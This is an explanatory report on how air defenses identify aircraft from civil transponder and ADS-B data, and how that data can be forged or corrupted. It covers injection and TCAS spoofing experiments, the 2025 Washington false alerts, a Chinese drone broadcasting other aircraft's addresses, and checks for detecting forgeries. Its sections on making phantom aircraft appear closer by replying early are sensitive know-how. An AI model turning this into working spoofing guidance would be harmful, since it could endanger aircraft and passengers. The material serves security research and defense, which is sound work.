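# Falsified and corrupted civil aircraft data in air defense and its testing

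## How an air defense identifies an aircraft, and how that information can be false

Air defense means finding aircraft and missiles, identifying the hostile ones, and stopping them. Outside a war zone nearly everything in the air is harmless, so much of the work is recognizing airliners and leaving them alone. Air-defense systems do this partly by using the code, call sign, altitude, and position that airliners transmit. Engineers designed these transmissions for air traffic control, whose participants all want to be identified correctly.

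The information an air defense uses to identify an aircraft can be false. A military aircraft can transmit a civil aircraft's identity. Someone with a radio can transmit messages that appear to come from an aircraft that does not exist. An airliner can unintentionally report the wrong position because of interference with its satellite navigation receiver. A defender may let an attacker through after believing false data, or shoot down an airliner after misidentifying it. Firing on a civil or friendly aircraft is called a wrongful engagement.

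An air-defense computer keeps a running record of each object, called a track, which gives the object's position, movement and presumed identity. The computer builds the track from the defender's own measurements and from what the aircraft reports about itself.

### What the defender measures and what the aircraft reports

An airliner is cruising at 800 km/h, 150 km from an air-defense site. Primary radar detects it first, by sending out a radio pulse and timing the echo. Range is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from 150 km away returns after one millisecond. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing. This works without any cooperation from the aircraft. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (Strohmeier, Schäfer and colleagues, 2016) lists several drawbacks. The radar needs several megawatts of power, it picks up hills,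 weather, flocks of birds and cars on elevated roads, and the civil version gives neither identity nor altitude. Many military radars do measure height. Civil controllers use primary radar mainly to detect the rare aircraft with a failed transponder, the radio that answers radar interrogations. Military surveillance needs primary radar because an intruder can switch its transponder off.

Secondary radar depends on that transponder. The ground station sends an interrogation signal on 1030 MHz, and the transponder replies on 1090 MHz. The radar again calculates the aircraft's position from the antenna's bearing and the round-trip time, after subtracting the transponder's known response delay. This measurement does not use GPS, so interference with satellite navigation does not affect it.

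In Mode A, an aircraft's transponder replies with a four-digit code that the controller has assigned, and in Mode C with the altitude from the aircraft's own altimeter. The newer Mode S adds a 24-bit address, which belongs to one aircraft under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The radar measures where the reply came from but does not verify who sent it. Flight crews enter the call sign themselves and can change it in the air; the transponder then signals the change for 18 seconds, according to *Background information on Mode A/C surveillance systems* from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. The address is less exposed to cockpit error, but installers program it, according to CFI Notebook's pilot-training notes, *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast*. Someone building a transmitter from a software-defined radio can enter any address. Strohmeier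 and colleagues point out that the address of a known and trusted aircraft may attract less suspicion than an unfamiliar one.

The airliner also transmits data unprompted through Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B). These unencrypted messages give its position and velocity about twice a second and its identity about every five seconds. The position normally comes from GPS. The US rule, eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, also requires barometric and geometric altitude, the aircraft's length and width, its 24-bit address, a category for the type of aircraft, the state of its collision-avoidance system, and several figures that grade the quality of the position. The pilot has to enter four of the required items: the Mode A code, the flight's identification, any emergency, and the "ident" signal that makes an aircraft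 stand out on a controller's screen.

A receiver that decodes an ADS-B message has measured almost nothing except that a signal arrived. ADS-B has no authentication, meaning that the message carries no signature or secret key with which the receiver could check the sender. *A Limited Demonstration of ADS-B Security* (Burfeind, Bowman and colleagues, 2019), a report from the US Air Force Test Pilot School, names air defense among the systems that this leaves open to invented, altered and deleted tracks. Strohmeier and colleagues write that an invented aircraft is impossible to tell from a real one by the radio message alone, and in 2016 they put the price of a capable transmitter at under $100.

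Multilateration can check an ADS-B position without a radar. Four or more receivers at known locations time the arrival of the same message, and the differences between those times show where it was sent from, whatever the message contains. The method is expensive, and in practice the operator's screen still takes the aircraft's name and altitude from the message, so only the position is checked. A group of well-synchronized transmitters could in theory falsify the arrival times too.

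When the same researchers surveyed 242 pilots, controllers and other aviation staff, about 60% of the controllers wrongly believed that Mode A, C and S replies had built-in security features.

### Friends, unknowns and flight plans

Military forces also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded interrogation and reply that grew out of the same wartime equipment as civil secondary radar. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) describes the version then in service. Its Mode 3 is the same as civil Mode A, with 4,096 possible codes, and airliners routinely answer it. In Mode 4, which is encrypted, the interrogator sends up to 32 pulses of coded data, and a transponder that accepts them as a valid friendly query returns three pulses after one of 16 possible delays. Mode 5 is the newer encrypted mode.

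An airliner has no military keys, so it cannot answer the encrypted question, but neither can an enemy aircraft or a friendly fighter whose transponder is broken or switched off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they had turned their transponders off on entering enemy airspace, for fear that the replies would give them away. A valid reply can therefore confirm a friend, but a missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is an enemy. According to the US Army manual *FM 44-46*, a missile gunner hears the result as beeps in the launcher. Two beeps mean a positive friend, on a Mode 4 reply, and one beep means a possible friend, on Mode 3. Many beeps mean unknown, and silence means that the equipment has malfunctioned. None of these signals means "enemy". An airliner can produce one beep at most, using a Mode 3 code that anybody can transmit.

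Two further checks use information that the defender already holds. The first is whether a flight plan exists for the aircraft's call sign and whether that flight should be there now. The second is whether the aircraft is where friendly aircraft are allowed to fly. Commanders can close a strip of airspace to friendly aircraft, let missile crews treat anything that enters it as hostile, and leave corridors through which friendly aircraft may pass. They have to move the corridors often, because an enemy who watches the traffic soon learns where they are. Both checks help, but neither is sufficient alone. Matching an aircraft to a flight plan relies on the identity it reports, so an impostor that copies a scheduled flight passes. A corridor check depends on an accurate position, and radar may place an airliner inside its corridor while ADS-B places it well outside.

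Some techniques identify an aircraft without relying on anything it transmits. The spinning fan and compressor blades of a jet engine shift the frequency of a radar echo in a pattern specific to that type of engine. This should at least distinguish a fighter from a transport, but it will not always distinguish a civil transport from a military one, since the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military freighter can have the same engine. The radar must also view the aircraft from the right angle. Trials on test ranges around 1993 still found that a few percent of the aircraft identified as hostile were friendly.

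Combining identification methods can reduce errors. Suppose an IFF system wrongly classes 10% of friends as hostile, and a second method makes the same mistake equally often. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that if the defender fires only when both methods class an aircraft as hostile, the error falls to 10% of 10%, or 1%. This holds only if the two methods fail independently, and the Office adds that battle damage could make both fail at once. Deliberate falsification is a worse case than damage. On most airliners, the Mode S reply and the ADS-B message come from the same transponder and carry the same address, so their agreement about the aircraft's identity is only one piece of evidence.

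### From data to a decision to fire

Before anyone can judge the airliner, a computer has to decide which reports belong to it. Engineers call this step association. The standard textbook method predicts where the track should be now and asks whether a new report is close enough, given the errors to be expected:

d² = (z − p)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − p)

Here z is the reported position, p is the predicted position, and S is a matrix that describes how far apart the two are expected to be in each direction. If d² is below a set limit, the system adds the report to the track. In one dimension, with an expected error of 200 meters, a report 300 meters from the prediction gives d = 1.5, and the system would normally add it to the track. A report 20 kilometers away gives d = 100, and the system starts a new track for it.

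If a computer matches radar echoes to aircraft reports by position, an airliner with a corrupted GPS position can appear as two objects: an unidentified echo and, at the false position, an identified aircraft that radar does not detect. A computer that matches by aircraft address would keep a single track but might shift it toward the false position. The matching rules of particular air-defense systems are seldom public.

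The air defense system then classifies the track by giving it a label. The US Army's Patriot missile system has six labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a Patriot battery in 1993 could not establish on its own that an aircraft was hostile and depended on higher headquarters for that. In a large battle, these messages could saturate the data links and arrive late. During the 1991 Gulf War, commanders dealt with the problem by forbidding Patriot crews to fire at aircraft. The crews shot down no friendly aircraft, but they also played essentially no part in defense against enemy aircraft.

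The computer then ranks the threats, largely by how soon each could reach something worth defending. Our airliner would take about 11 minutes if it flew straight at the site. The last step is engagement, which involves choosing a weapon and when to fire it. In most modes, the computer recommends and a person decides. Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which the computer engages tracks that meet its criteria unless the operator intervenes.

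Newer software is shortening the planning step. In 2024 Northrop Grumman announced an AI-driven battle manager for Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control, the US Army system that links its defenses against drones, rockets and mortar shells. The company had field-tested it at Yuma Proving Grounds that summer and says it produces an engagement plan in under a quarter of a second (Breaking Defense, *Northrop Grumman adds AI to Army's command system for counter-drone defense*, 2024). A person may still have to approve the plan. But faster planning does not make an aircraft's label more accurate, and an operator who receives plans that quickly has little time to ask where a label came from.

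### Where civil data enter real systems

The fullest public record concerns NORAD, the US and Canadian command that guards North American airspace. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, once listed the display of civil flight plans among the deficiencies of NORAD's older system, the Battle Control System-Fixed, so the system's buyers evidently wanted those plans on the screen. DOT&E's *Battle Control System* describes the military counterpart, a function that matches the day's orders for military flights with the aircraft on the display.

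In 2016 the Air Force was looking for a way to add ADS-B. *Hanscom looks to leverage industry to improve air picture*, an Air Force article by Welsh, gives the reasons: better accuracy, more detail about each aircraft and, for Canada, coverage of areas that its surveillance could not reach. One officer gave the example of a track that seemed stuck in one place. An operator could look up the aircraft category in its ADS-B message and see that it was a helicopter, "instead of tasking resources to get a visual confirmation". This is a sensible way to save resources in peacetime, but it replaces a visual check with information that the sender enters. The article describes a plan and does not establish that the Air Force carried it out on the system it discusses.

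The replacement is Cloud-Based Command and Control, which the Air Force had delivered to all of NORAD's air defense sectors by September 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024). DOT&E's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)* describes its purpose as providing a single fused air picture with automated decision aids. The Western Air Defense Sector's *WADS rolls out new cloud-based command and control system* adds that it uses artificial intelligence and machine learning to assist decision makers. In 2026 the Air Force picked SciTec to supply the software that merges the system's military and civilian data feeds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SciTec selected to provide data fusion backbone for Air Force cloud-based command-and-control*. None of these descriptions names ADS-B as one of the civilian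 feeds. The database vendor Kinetica comes closer in *Fast, mission-critical air domain awareness*, which lists NORAD as a customer and includes ADS-B, radar and air routes among the data that its product combines.

The evidence is more direct for defense against drones. Australian Defence Magazine's *DroneShield integrates ADS-B into its ecosystem* reports that DroneShield, an Australian manufacturer, has added ADS-B to its command system DroneSentry-C2, which uses the company's own AI software to help cross-reference its data feeds. C-UAS Hub's *DroneShield adds ADS-B integration to DroneSentry C2 platform* says the aim is to reduce the risk of mistaking a legitimate aircraft for a hostile drone.

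How much weight any of these systems gives to ADS-B is not public. An officer told Welsh that the Battle Control System-Fixed assigned "different values" to its various sources, but did not give the values. The published descriptions also don't explain what happens when a radar and an ADS-B message disagree. The documented uses of ADS-B tend toward explaining a track as harmless, which is the conclusion a disguised attacker would want.

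### Four cases

"Spoofing" is used loosely for several different things. GNSS (global navigation satellite systems, meaning GPS and its equivalents) spoofing uses counterfeit satellite signals to make a receiver calculate a false position or time. GNSS jamming uses radio noise to stop the receiver from calculating a position. Both act on a real aircraft. ADS-B injection means transmitting ADS-B messages for an aircraft that does not exist or is not there, so it needs no aircraft. The table lists these separately from a false identity and a transponder that is off. It applies when each radar has a clear view and is not being jammed.

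| Case | Primary radar | Secondary radar | ADS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected aircraft | No echo at the claimed position | No reply from the claimed position, unless the sender forges replies as well | An apparently normal aircraft |
| Real aircraft, false identity | Echo at the true position | True position, false code or address | Usually the true position, with a false identity |
| Real aircraft, corrupted position | Echo at the true position | True position, true identity | True identity, with a wrong or missing position |
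| Silent aircraft | Echo at the true position | Nothing | Nothing |

An injected aircraft is easy to expose only where a primary radar covers the spot. ADS-B is therefore hardest to check in the places where it adds most to a defender's reach. Forging the secondary radar reply as well takes more skill. The radar measures bearing with a directional antenna and distance by timing the reply, so the forger has to answer from a plausible direction at a plausible moment.

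An aircraft that broadcasts a corrupted position can at first look like two aircraft, a silent one with a radar echo but no ADS-B message and an injected one with an ADS-B message but no echo. Secondary radar can show that both signals belong to the same aircraft, because the aircraft's reply comes from the location of the echo and carries the same address as the ADS-B message. An older interrogator that cannot read addresses could use the four-digit code instead, since ADS-B messages also contain it.

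When an aircraft uses a false identity, the sensors may not conflict. The radar echo, the transponder reply and the broadcast all give the same position, and the reply and the broadcast give the same identity. Any reason to doubt that identity has to come from other evidence, such as a missing flight plan, the real owner of the address appearing elsewhere, an engine signature that does not match, or a flight path that no airline would fly.

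A silent aircraft may be an intruder or an airliner with a dead transponder. Silence on ADS-B alone is even weaker evidence of an intruder. In *OpenSky Report 2017*, Schäfer, Strohmeier and colleagues used a worldwide network of volunteers' receivers to identify 6,024 military aircraft transmitting Mode S in April 2017, and found that only 42.9% of military aircraft used ADS-B. They recognized many of them by their addresses, because air forces usually reserve a block of addresses. Those of the US Air Force, for example, tend to begin with AE. This method works only if a military aircraft transmits its own address.

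## False aircraft created by radio: ADS-B injection experiments

An injected aircraft exists only as a series of radio messages. Researchers began creating such aircraft in laboratories in 2012 and found almost immediately that ADS-B receivers accept them. Much of the later work has tried to deceive equipment that makes its own measurement of an aircraft's distance, which is harder.

### The first laboratory demonstrations

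In *Ghost in the Air(Traffic)*, Costin and Francillon (2012) connected a software-defined radio, which sends signals generated by a computer program, to a hobbyist ADS-B receiver. They used a cable instead of antennas so that no real pilot or controller could pick up the signals.

The researchers sent two kinds of message. For a replay, they recorded genuine ADS-B transmissions and played them back later. For an impersonation, they wrote the contents themselves and encoded them in the ADS-B format. The receiver accepted both. Replay is harder to defend against because the message is an exact copy of a genuine one, sent at the wrong time.

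Sending the signal through a cable avoided some practical problems. A signal sent over the air has to overcome distance and obstacles, and it competes with transmissions from every other aircraft on the frequency. Costin and Francillon answered that an amplifier and an antenna would be enough, which is plausible for a receiver within sight of the transmitter. The type of receiver matters more, because a hobbyist's set shows whatever it decodes, whereas a control center can check for a flight plan or a radar echo. Costin and Francillon knew that controllers had manual procedures for validating doubtful aircraft. They argued that a steady stream of false aircraft would stress controllers and lead to mistakes, but they did not test this.

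Matthias Schäfer, Vincent Lenders and Ivan Martinovic followed in 2013 with *Experimental Analysis of Attacks on Next Generation Air Traffic Communication*. They used controlled laboratory experiments to determine which attacks were practical and what limited them. Besides adding single false aircraft, they considered flooding a receiver with false aircraft, making a real aircraft disappear by jamming its messages, and changing a real aircraft's apparent path. They concluded that no safety-critical decision should rely on ADS-B alone. This conclusion does not settle how well a system withstands these attacks when it combines ADS-B with radar, as air traffic control and air defense systems usually do.

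These papers drew attention because they showed that the attack was cheap. Strohmeier and colleagues describe an older assumption in aviation that only armed forces and governments could afford to interfere with surveillance signals. Software-defined radios made that assumption obsolete. In air defense, cost was never much of a barrier to an attack, since the likely attacker is an armed force.

### Deceiving a system that measures distance

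Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and measures their distance as a secondary radar does. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a warning called a traffic advisory. It may then issue a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend that pilots must obey at once, even if a controller has told them otherwise.

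To trigger a TCAS resolution advisory, an attacker has to answer the airliner's interrogations at the right moments as well as send false ADS-B messages. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) describes how an attacker could track the target through the target's own broadcasts and reply as if a second aircraft were converging on it. TCAS orders a climb if the false aircraft is below the target and a descent if it is above. *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities* (2020) describes a "Phantom Aircraft" attack of this type that uses open-source software and a low-cost radio.

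Timing was the main obstacle to attacking TCAS by radio. Each microsecond of extra delay makes the false aircraft appear 150 meters farther away. A radio that relies on an ordinary computer to compose its replies answers so late that the false aircraft appears beyond the range at which TCAS would react. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *On a Collision Course* and carried out the first working radio attacks on TCAS. According to the paper, all previous attempts had failed. The new attacks imitated a Mode S transponder, took full control of the collision-avoidance display and produced resolution advisories. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then issued an advisory in which it described the attack as unlikely outside a laboratory and said that no mitigation was available.

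Wang, Tresoldi and colleagues (2022) used low-cost hardware and open-source software to deceive FLARM, a separate collision-warning system popular with glider pilots. Their attack could interact with receivers in the air and on the ground.

Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, turned to the older Mode C reply, which contains only an altitude. A genuine transponder waits 3 microseconds before answering a Mode C interrogation, and TCAS subtracts that wait when it calculates the range:

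range = ½ × c × (ΔT − 3 μs)

Here ΔT is the time between interrogation and reply, and c is the speed of light. If the forger replies τ microseconds too early, the calculated range shrinks by ½cτ, or 150 meters per microsecond. The forger can easily make a false aircraft look more distant by delaying the reply. To make it look closer, the forger must reply sooner than a real transponder could. This is possible because the interrogation follows a fixed pattern, so a fast enough device can begin its reply before the interrogation has ended.

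Longo and colleagues calculated that the most aggressive version could reduce the range by more than 3.5 km. They built a less aggressive version that does not produce duplicate aircraft and tested it inside a shielded enclosure. It replied to all 3,022 altitude interrogations and none of the 3,079 identity interrogations, and reduced the range by 1.9 km on average, with a spread of less than 100 meters. Its replies passed every check by a certified avionics tester except power, because the set-up had no amplifier. The experiment measured the timing of replies and did not involve an aircraft in flight.

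The result weakens one of the checks available to an air defense. A secondary radar calculates distance in the same way as TCAS, so a transmitter can falsify that distance too. TCAS bases its resolution advisories on range, closing speed and altitude, and its estimate of direction can be wrong by as much as 27 degrees. A ground radar's narrow beam, however, would normally place the false aircraft somewhere along the line from the radar through the transmitter.

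### The alerts over Washington

Longo and colleagues chose Mode C because of an incident at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on the morning of March 1, 2025. For three hours, airliners on approach received warnings about an aircraft that nobody could see. The researchers reconstructed the incident from recordings of the pilots' radio calls and from the ADS-B messages that aircraft send when TCAS issues a resolution advisory.

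Of the ten aircraft identified as affected, eight received resolution advisories, all to descend, and two received only traffic advisories. Three of the ten broke off their landings. The ADS-B data contained 110 messages about the intruder, of which 106 gave its altitude as 2,300 feet. The median distance was 370 meters. Visibility was good enough for visual approaches, but no pilot saw an intruder, and the control tower knew of no traffic there.

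The researchers drew a circle around each airliner at the distance that TCAS had measured. The circles did not cross at one point, as they would have if a stationary object had caused the alerts and the distances were right. Either an unseen object had flown beside one airliner after another, or the distances were false. Longo and colleagues favor a transmitter on the ground as the explanation. Aireon, which collects ADS-B data by satellite, had analyzed the event and also considered a ground transmitter possible, whether for "testing or spoofing".

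Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote to two cabinet secretaries that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator and air traffic control provider, had analyzed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a counter-drone system. According to their letter, the FAA found that the Secret Service had activated the system at a nearby military site, operated it outside agreed limits, and not notified the FAA. Senator Ted Cruz blamed both the Secret Service and the Navy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* quotes him as attributing the alerts to counter-drone tests in the same frequency band as TCAS. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to Cruz, the FAA had warned against this.

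The Secret Service denied conducting such testing on that date, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The denial does not necessarily contradict the FAA's finding. Larsen and Thompson asked whether the Secret Service had switched the system on for a test or in response to a suspected drone.

The same altitude appeared 106 times out of 110, which random interference would be very unlikely to produce, so something was probably sending well-formed replies. *Unknown Target* calls the event consistent with a deliberate cyberattack. That reading is stronger than the evidence requires, because a test signal with a fixed altitude would look the same and nobody has published what the counter-drone system transmitted. Longo and colleagues themselves say that finding a transmitter does not establish who was operating it or why.

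They also tried to locate the transmitter from the alerts. Their program started with a thousand possible locations and gave more weight to those that fitted each new distance and bearing. The best estimate lay about 900 meters from the center of P-56B, a small area of restricted airspace near the approach path. The paper's figure of 94.1% for P-56B means that a location there is 94.1% as likely as the program's best estimate, not that there is a 94.1% chance the transmitter was there.

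The radar did not keep the airliners from descending, which is the most useful detail for air defense. The controllers had no sign of another aircraft and told the pilots so, but the instruction to descend came from a computer that did not use the radar.

### The drawing over Mar-a-Lago

In the early hours of January 28, 2026, an aircraft appeared to draw a caricature of Vice President J.D. Vance above Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida estate. The track was visible on ADS-B Exchange, a website that maps aircraft using data from volunteers' receivers. Know Your Meme identifies the aircraft as a VC-25A, the modified Boeing 747 best known as Air Force One, though some accounts associated the drawing with Air Force Two. Supercar Blondie's *A fake Air Force One seemed to appear over the United States* says that no such flight took place.

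The false data probably never went out by radio, although many people described it as spoofed ADS-B. In the Hacker News discussion *Somebody used spoofed ADSB signals to raster the meme of JD Vance*, started by wubin, a user called paulirish pointed out that the aircraft was missing from other tracking sites. Volunteers typically send their receiver data to several sites at once, so a radio transmission strong enough to sustain a long drawing over a populated coast should have reached many receivers and shown up on several maps. The aircraft appeared only on ADS-B Exchange, which suggests that somebody sent the site invented data over the internet.

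Users made this comparison, and neither the website's operator nor the authorities have confirmed it. A very weak transmission that reached a single volunteer could have left the same trace. But the internet explanation is simpler, and it would make the event a different kind of injection from those in the laboratory experiments. An air defense that imports aircraft positions from an outside network has to rely on everyone who contributes to it, because its own antennas cannot check a message that was never sent by radio.

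### Checking where a message came from

When a false message does travel by radio, multilateration can test where it started. Suppose a message claims that an aircraft is 40 km from receiver A and 70 km from receiver B. The signal should reach A first, by

(70 km − 40 km) ÷ 300,000 km/s = 100 microseconds

Now suppose the transmitter is really in a van parked halfway between the two receivers. The message reaches both at nearly the same time, and the claim is off by 30 km. A timing error of one microsecond corresponds to only 300 meters, so receiver clocks that agree to within a few microseconds would be more than accurate enough to detect the false claim.

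With only two receivers, the forger could drive to a place that is also 30 km nearer to A than to B. On a map, these places form a curve called a hyperbola. The false aircraft's movement makes this harder. An airliner at 250 meters per second covers 2.5 km in ten seconds, which can change the expected difference in arrival time by up to 17 microseconds, while the difference for a parked van stays the same. To pass the test, the forger would have to keep the false aircraft on the hyperbola or move the van so that its time difference keeps matching the aircraft's. A third receiver narrows the possibilities, and a fourth allows the system to calculate altitude as well.

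The method fails when too few receivers pick up the message, since a single receiver has nothing to compare. A forger with a directional antenna may be able to reach only one station, although a high-flying airliner that only one station picks up should arouse suspicion. Jamming or spoofing GPS can also disrupt the timing of receivers that set their clocks by it, so the check may be least reliable during an attack.

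An airborne transmitter is harder to detect. Costin and Francillon wrote that researchers had largely overlooked this kind of attacker, and gave drones and devices in checked luggage as examples. A drone that flies exactly where its messages place it will pass multilateration with any number of receivers, because the position is true. Only the identity is false, as when a military drone broadcasts the address of a civil aircraft. Radar might still show an echo too small or a speed too low for an airliner.

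Frequency gives a second check. An aircraft flying toward a receiver at 250 meters per second raises the frequency of its signal slightly through the Doppler effect:

1090 MHz × 250 ÷ 300,000,000 ≈ 900 Hz

A parked transmitter produces no such shift. However, transponders do not all transmit at exactly 1090 MHz. The device that Longo and colleagues built was measured at 1089.99 MHz, 10,000 Hz too low, and still passed the certified tester's check. A single frequency reading is therefore a poor measure of speed. Comparing readings from two receivers works better because the transmitter's own error is the same at both. If one receiver is ahead of the aircraft and the other behind, the readings should differ by about 1,800 Hz. A forger can alter the frequency to match the shift expected at one receiver, but cannot send a different frequency to each with a single ordinary transmission.

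Bearing is the most practical check for a defender with only one site. A direction-finding antenna shows whether a message came from roughly the direction of the aircraft's claimed position. An error of one degree amounts to 2.6 km at a distance of 150 km, which is accurate enough to expose most stationary transmitters. The check fails when the transmitter is on the line between the receiver and the false aircraft. A false aircraft that appears to fly straight at the receiver stays on that line, but one that crosses from left to right soon leaves it.

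### Whether radar filters out false aircraft

Many people in aviation doubt that ADS-B injection matters in practice. According to Strohmeier and colleagues, they argue that air traffic control already has many checks and balances, and that its designers rely on redundancy. The most important of these checks against an injected aircraft is fusion with radar, in which software compares each ADS-B report with the radar picture and discards or flags a report that has no echo.

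The argument is sound for a busy region where several overlapping radars work continuously from known sites. A controller there can also call the pilot or ask a neighboring center. None of the laboratory experiments described above defeated such a system.

A mobile air-defense unit with one radar has less to work with. Suppose that it also has an ADS-B receiver mounted beside the radar. Radar pulses and ADS-B messages both travel in nearly straight lines, so the unit should normally be able to see any aircraft that it can hear. The approximate limit, in kilometers, is

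4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the aircraft in meters. With an antenna 10 meters above flat ground and an aircraft at 100 meters, the limit is about 54 km. If a message arrives directly from an aircraft that claims to be at that height 90 km away, the unit has good reason to doubt it, even without using the radar.

This can go wrong in several ways. Many mobile radars search only a sector of the sky. Crews may switch a radar off to avoid missiles that home on its transmissions, or an enemy may jam it. A radar that ignores stationary objects by looking for motion toward or away from it may also lose an aircraft crossing at right angles, so a missing echo does not always mean that no aircraft is there. And if the ADS-B report came over a data link from a distant receiver, the aircraft may be well beyond the unit's own horizon, where the unit's radar can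 neither confirm nor disprove the report.

Multilateration is also of limited use to such a unit. If it places its receivers 1 km apart and times signals to a tenth of a microsecond, it can measure direction to within about 1.7 degrees. At 100 km, that leaves an uncertainty of about 3 km from side to side, and the distance remains almost unknown, so in effect the unit can check only an aircraft's bearing. To do better, it needs receivers spread over tens of kilometers with reliable communications between them, which is difficult for a unit that has to keep moving.

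Even with a perfect radar, the software needs a rule for ADS-B reports that match no radar echo. Deleting them all would remove false aircraft, but it would also remove reports from real airliners whose positions were corrupted. A safer rule would be to keep each report, mark its position as unreliable, and use secondary radar to look for the same address nearby. This takes longer than deletion, and an attacker can use up the time available by injecting dozens of aircraft.

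### Authentication

One remedy is to add digital signatures, which ADS-B lacks. The sender would compute a signature with a secret key, and anyone could check it with the matching public key. However, a common type of signature takes 512 bits, while a long Mode S message has 112, of which ADS-B can use 56 for its contents. Each signature would therefore need ten messages on a frequency that is already crowded.

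A shorter code based on a shared secret would fit more easily. But every receiver able to check the code could also forge it, and the same secret would have to stay safe in aircraft and ground stations worldwide. Armed forces can manage this better because they control their own equipment. Costin and Francillon note that militaries have secure versions of these signals, whose specifications are not public. Either scheme would also need a time stamp, or a forger could replay an old message.

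Longo and colleagues point out that cryptographic schemes are also vulnerable during the transition, while aircraft with old and new equipment share the sky. Receivers must still accept unsigned messages from aircraft with old equipment, so a forger can pretend to be one of them. Strohmeier and colleagues put a typical development cycle in aviation at 20 to 30 years.

Authentication would stop the attacks in the early experiments, but it would be less useful to an air defense than to an air traffic controller. An airliner that has calculated the wrong position from false GPS signals would sign that position. A government that issues keys to its own civil aircraft could give one to a military aircraft. The signature would identify the key that produced the message, but the defender would still have to decide whether to believe the contents.

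### Monitoring by the FAA

The false alerts in Washington lasted three hours and were explained later. Longo and colleagues estimate that their method could have narrowed the search to 4.3 square kilometers in under an hour, after two aircraft encounters. The data were already available, but nobody had a system that used them this way.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this is a general weakness. Its September 2026 report, *Aviation Cybersecurity*, concludes that the FAA has identified the threats to aviation's radio signals but has not finished assessing the risks or the measures against them. According to *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA had completed no formal risk assessment for seven of the eight radio-dependent systems GAO examined.

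The FAA also has no defined means of detecting all such threats as they happen. According to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, suitable tools exist, but without them the agency can investigate an incident only after somebody reports it. FAA officials named budget constraints as a key reason the agency lacks these tools. The article cites the example of interference with satellite navigation around Dallas in 2022, which delayed more than 230 departures.

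GAO found similar weaknesses in the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange, which lack adequate authentication and encryption. An attacker could, for example, send a false cancellation of a flight's clearance. GAO made nine recommendations, including continuous monitoring and stronger authentication for the text messages, and the Department of Transportation accepted all nine on the FAA's behalf. GAO's summary does not single out ADS-B, but the findings limit how far the military can rely on civil data, because an air-defense center that receives aircraft positions from the FAA cannot count on the FAA to notice interference while it is happening.

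## A Chinese military drone broadcasting other aircraft's identities

A real aircraft that transmits another aircraft's 24-bit address passes a multilateration check, because the position it broadcasts is correct. In February 2026 Reuters reported that a large Chinese military drone had been flying over the South China Sea under such false addresses since August 2025.

The Reuters investigation, carried by The Jerusalem Post, uses data from Flightradar24, a website that maps aircraft using volunteers' receivers. Reuters counted at least 23 flights under the call sign YILO4200. On most of them, the drone transmitted the address of an Ilyushin Il-62, an old four-engined jet that Rada Airlines of Belarus flies as a freighter. On others, it appeared as a Royal Air Force (RAF) Typhoon fighter, a North Korean Il-62 or an unidentified Gulfstream business jet. From mid-December, it also flew in northwest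 China, where it appeared as a Pilatus PC-12, a small propeller aircraft, on February 15.

### The flights from Hainan

The drone took off from Qionghai Boao, a joint civil and military airport on the Chinese island of Hainan. It often stayed up for hours, flying star or hourglass shapes over the same stretch of sea. Some flights went east toward the Philippines, passing near the disputed Paracel Islands, and others went down the coast of Vietnam.

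On the flight of August 5–6, the drone began with the Typhoon's address, changed to those of three other aircraft over about 20 minutes, and landed as the Rada Airlines jet. Software that sorts reports by address would have repeatedly shown one aircraft vanishing and another appearing at the same spot, while software that sorts them by position would have kept a single track and recorded the changes. A change of address in flight is a strong warning, but only a defender watching at the time sees it, and a crew can avoid giving this warning by setting the false address before takeoff.

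The drone kept its own call sign, YILO4200, which made the disguise much weaker. Rada's Il-62 used a different call sign, and analysts could use YILO4200 to connect flights that otherwise seemed to belong to unrelated aircraft.

Analysts have inferred from several kinds of evidence that the drone is a Wing Loong 2. Amelia Smith, who tracks flights online, first identified it by comparing flight data with state press reports and government announcements. Ben Lewis, founder of the data platform PLATracker, and other analysts agree with her. Satellite images from July, September and January show large drones parked at Boao. The Wing Loong 2 has a wingspan of 20.5 meters and resembles the American Reaper. Reuters could not establish which Chinese agency operated the drone, and China's defense ministry did not answer questions.

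A programming mistake is an unlikely explanation. Ian Petchenik of Flightradar24 said the company had seen apparently accidental miscodings, addresses that do not exist and corrupted data before, but nothing like this. If a technician enters the wrong address once, the aircraft will normally broadcast that same address on every flight, but this drone used several, four of them in one night.

### Finding one address in two places

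On November 18, 2025, the drone was flying under the address of Rada's Il-62 when the real Il-62 took off near Belarus for Tehran. Taipei Times, which also ran the Reuters story, notes that the real jet had been active throughout the period. Anyone tracking aircraft in both regions could have seen that one of the two was using a false address.

A computer can look for this by calculating how fast a single aircraft would have had to travel to send both messages:

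required speed = distance between the two positions ÷ time between the two messages

Belarus is about 7,500 km from Hainan. If messages with the same address arrive from both places a minute apart, a single aircraft would have to fly at 450,000 km/h to send them both. The reports can conflict even if the two aircraft are never airborne at the same time. The journey takes more than eight hours at 900 km/h, so one aircraft could not appear in Hainan and then in Belarus five hours later.

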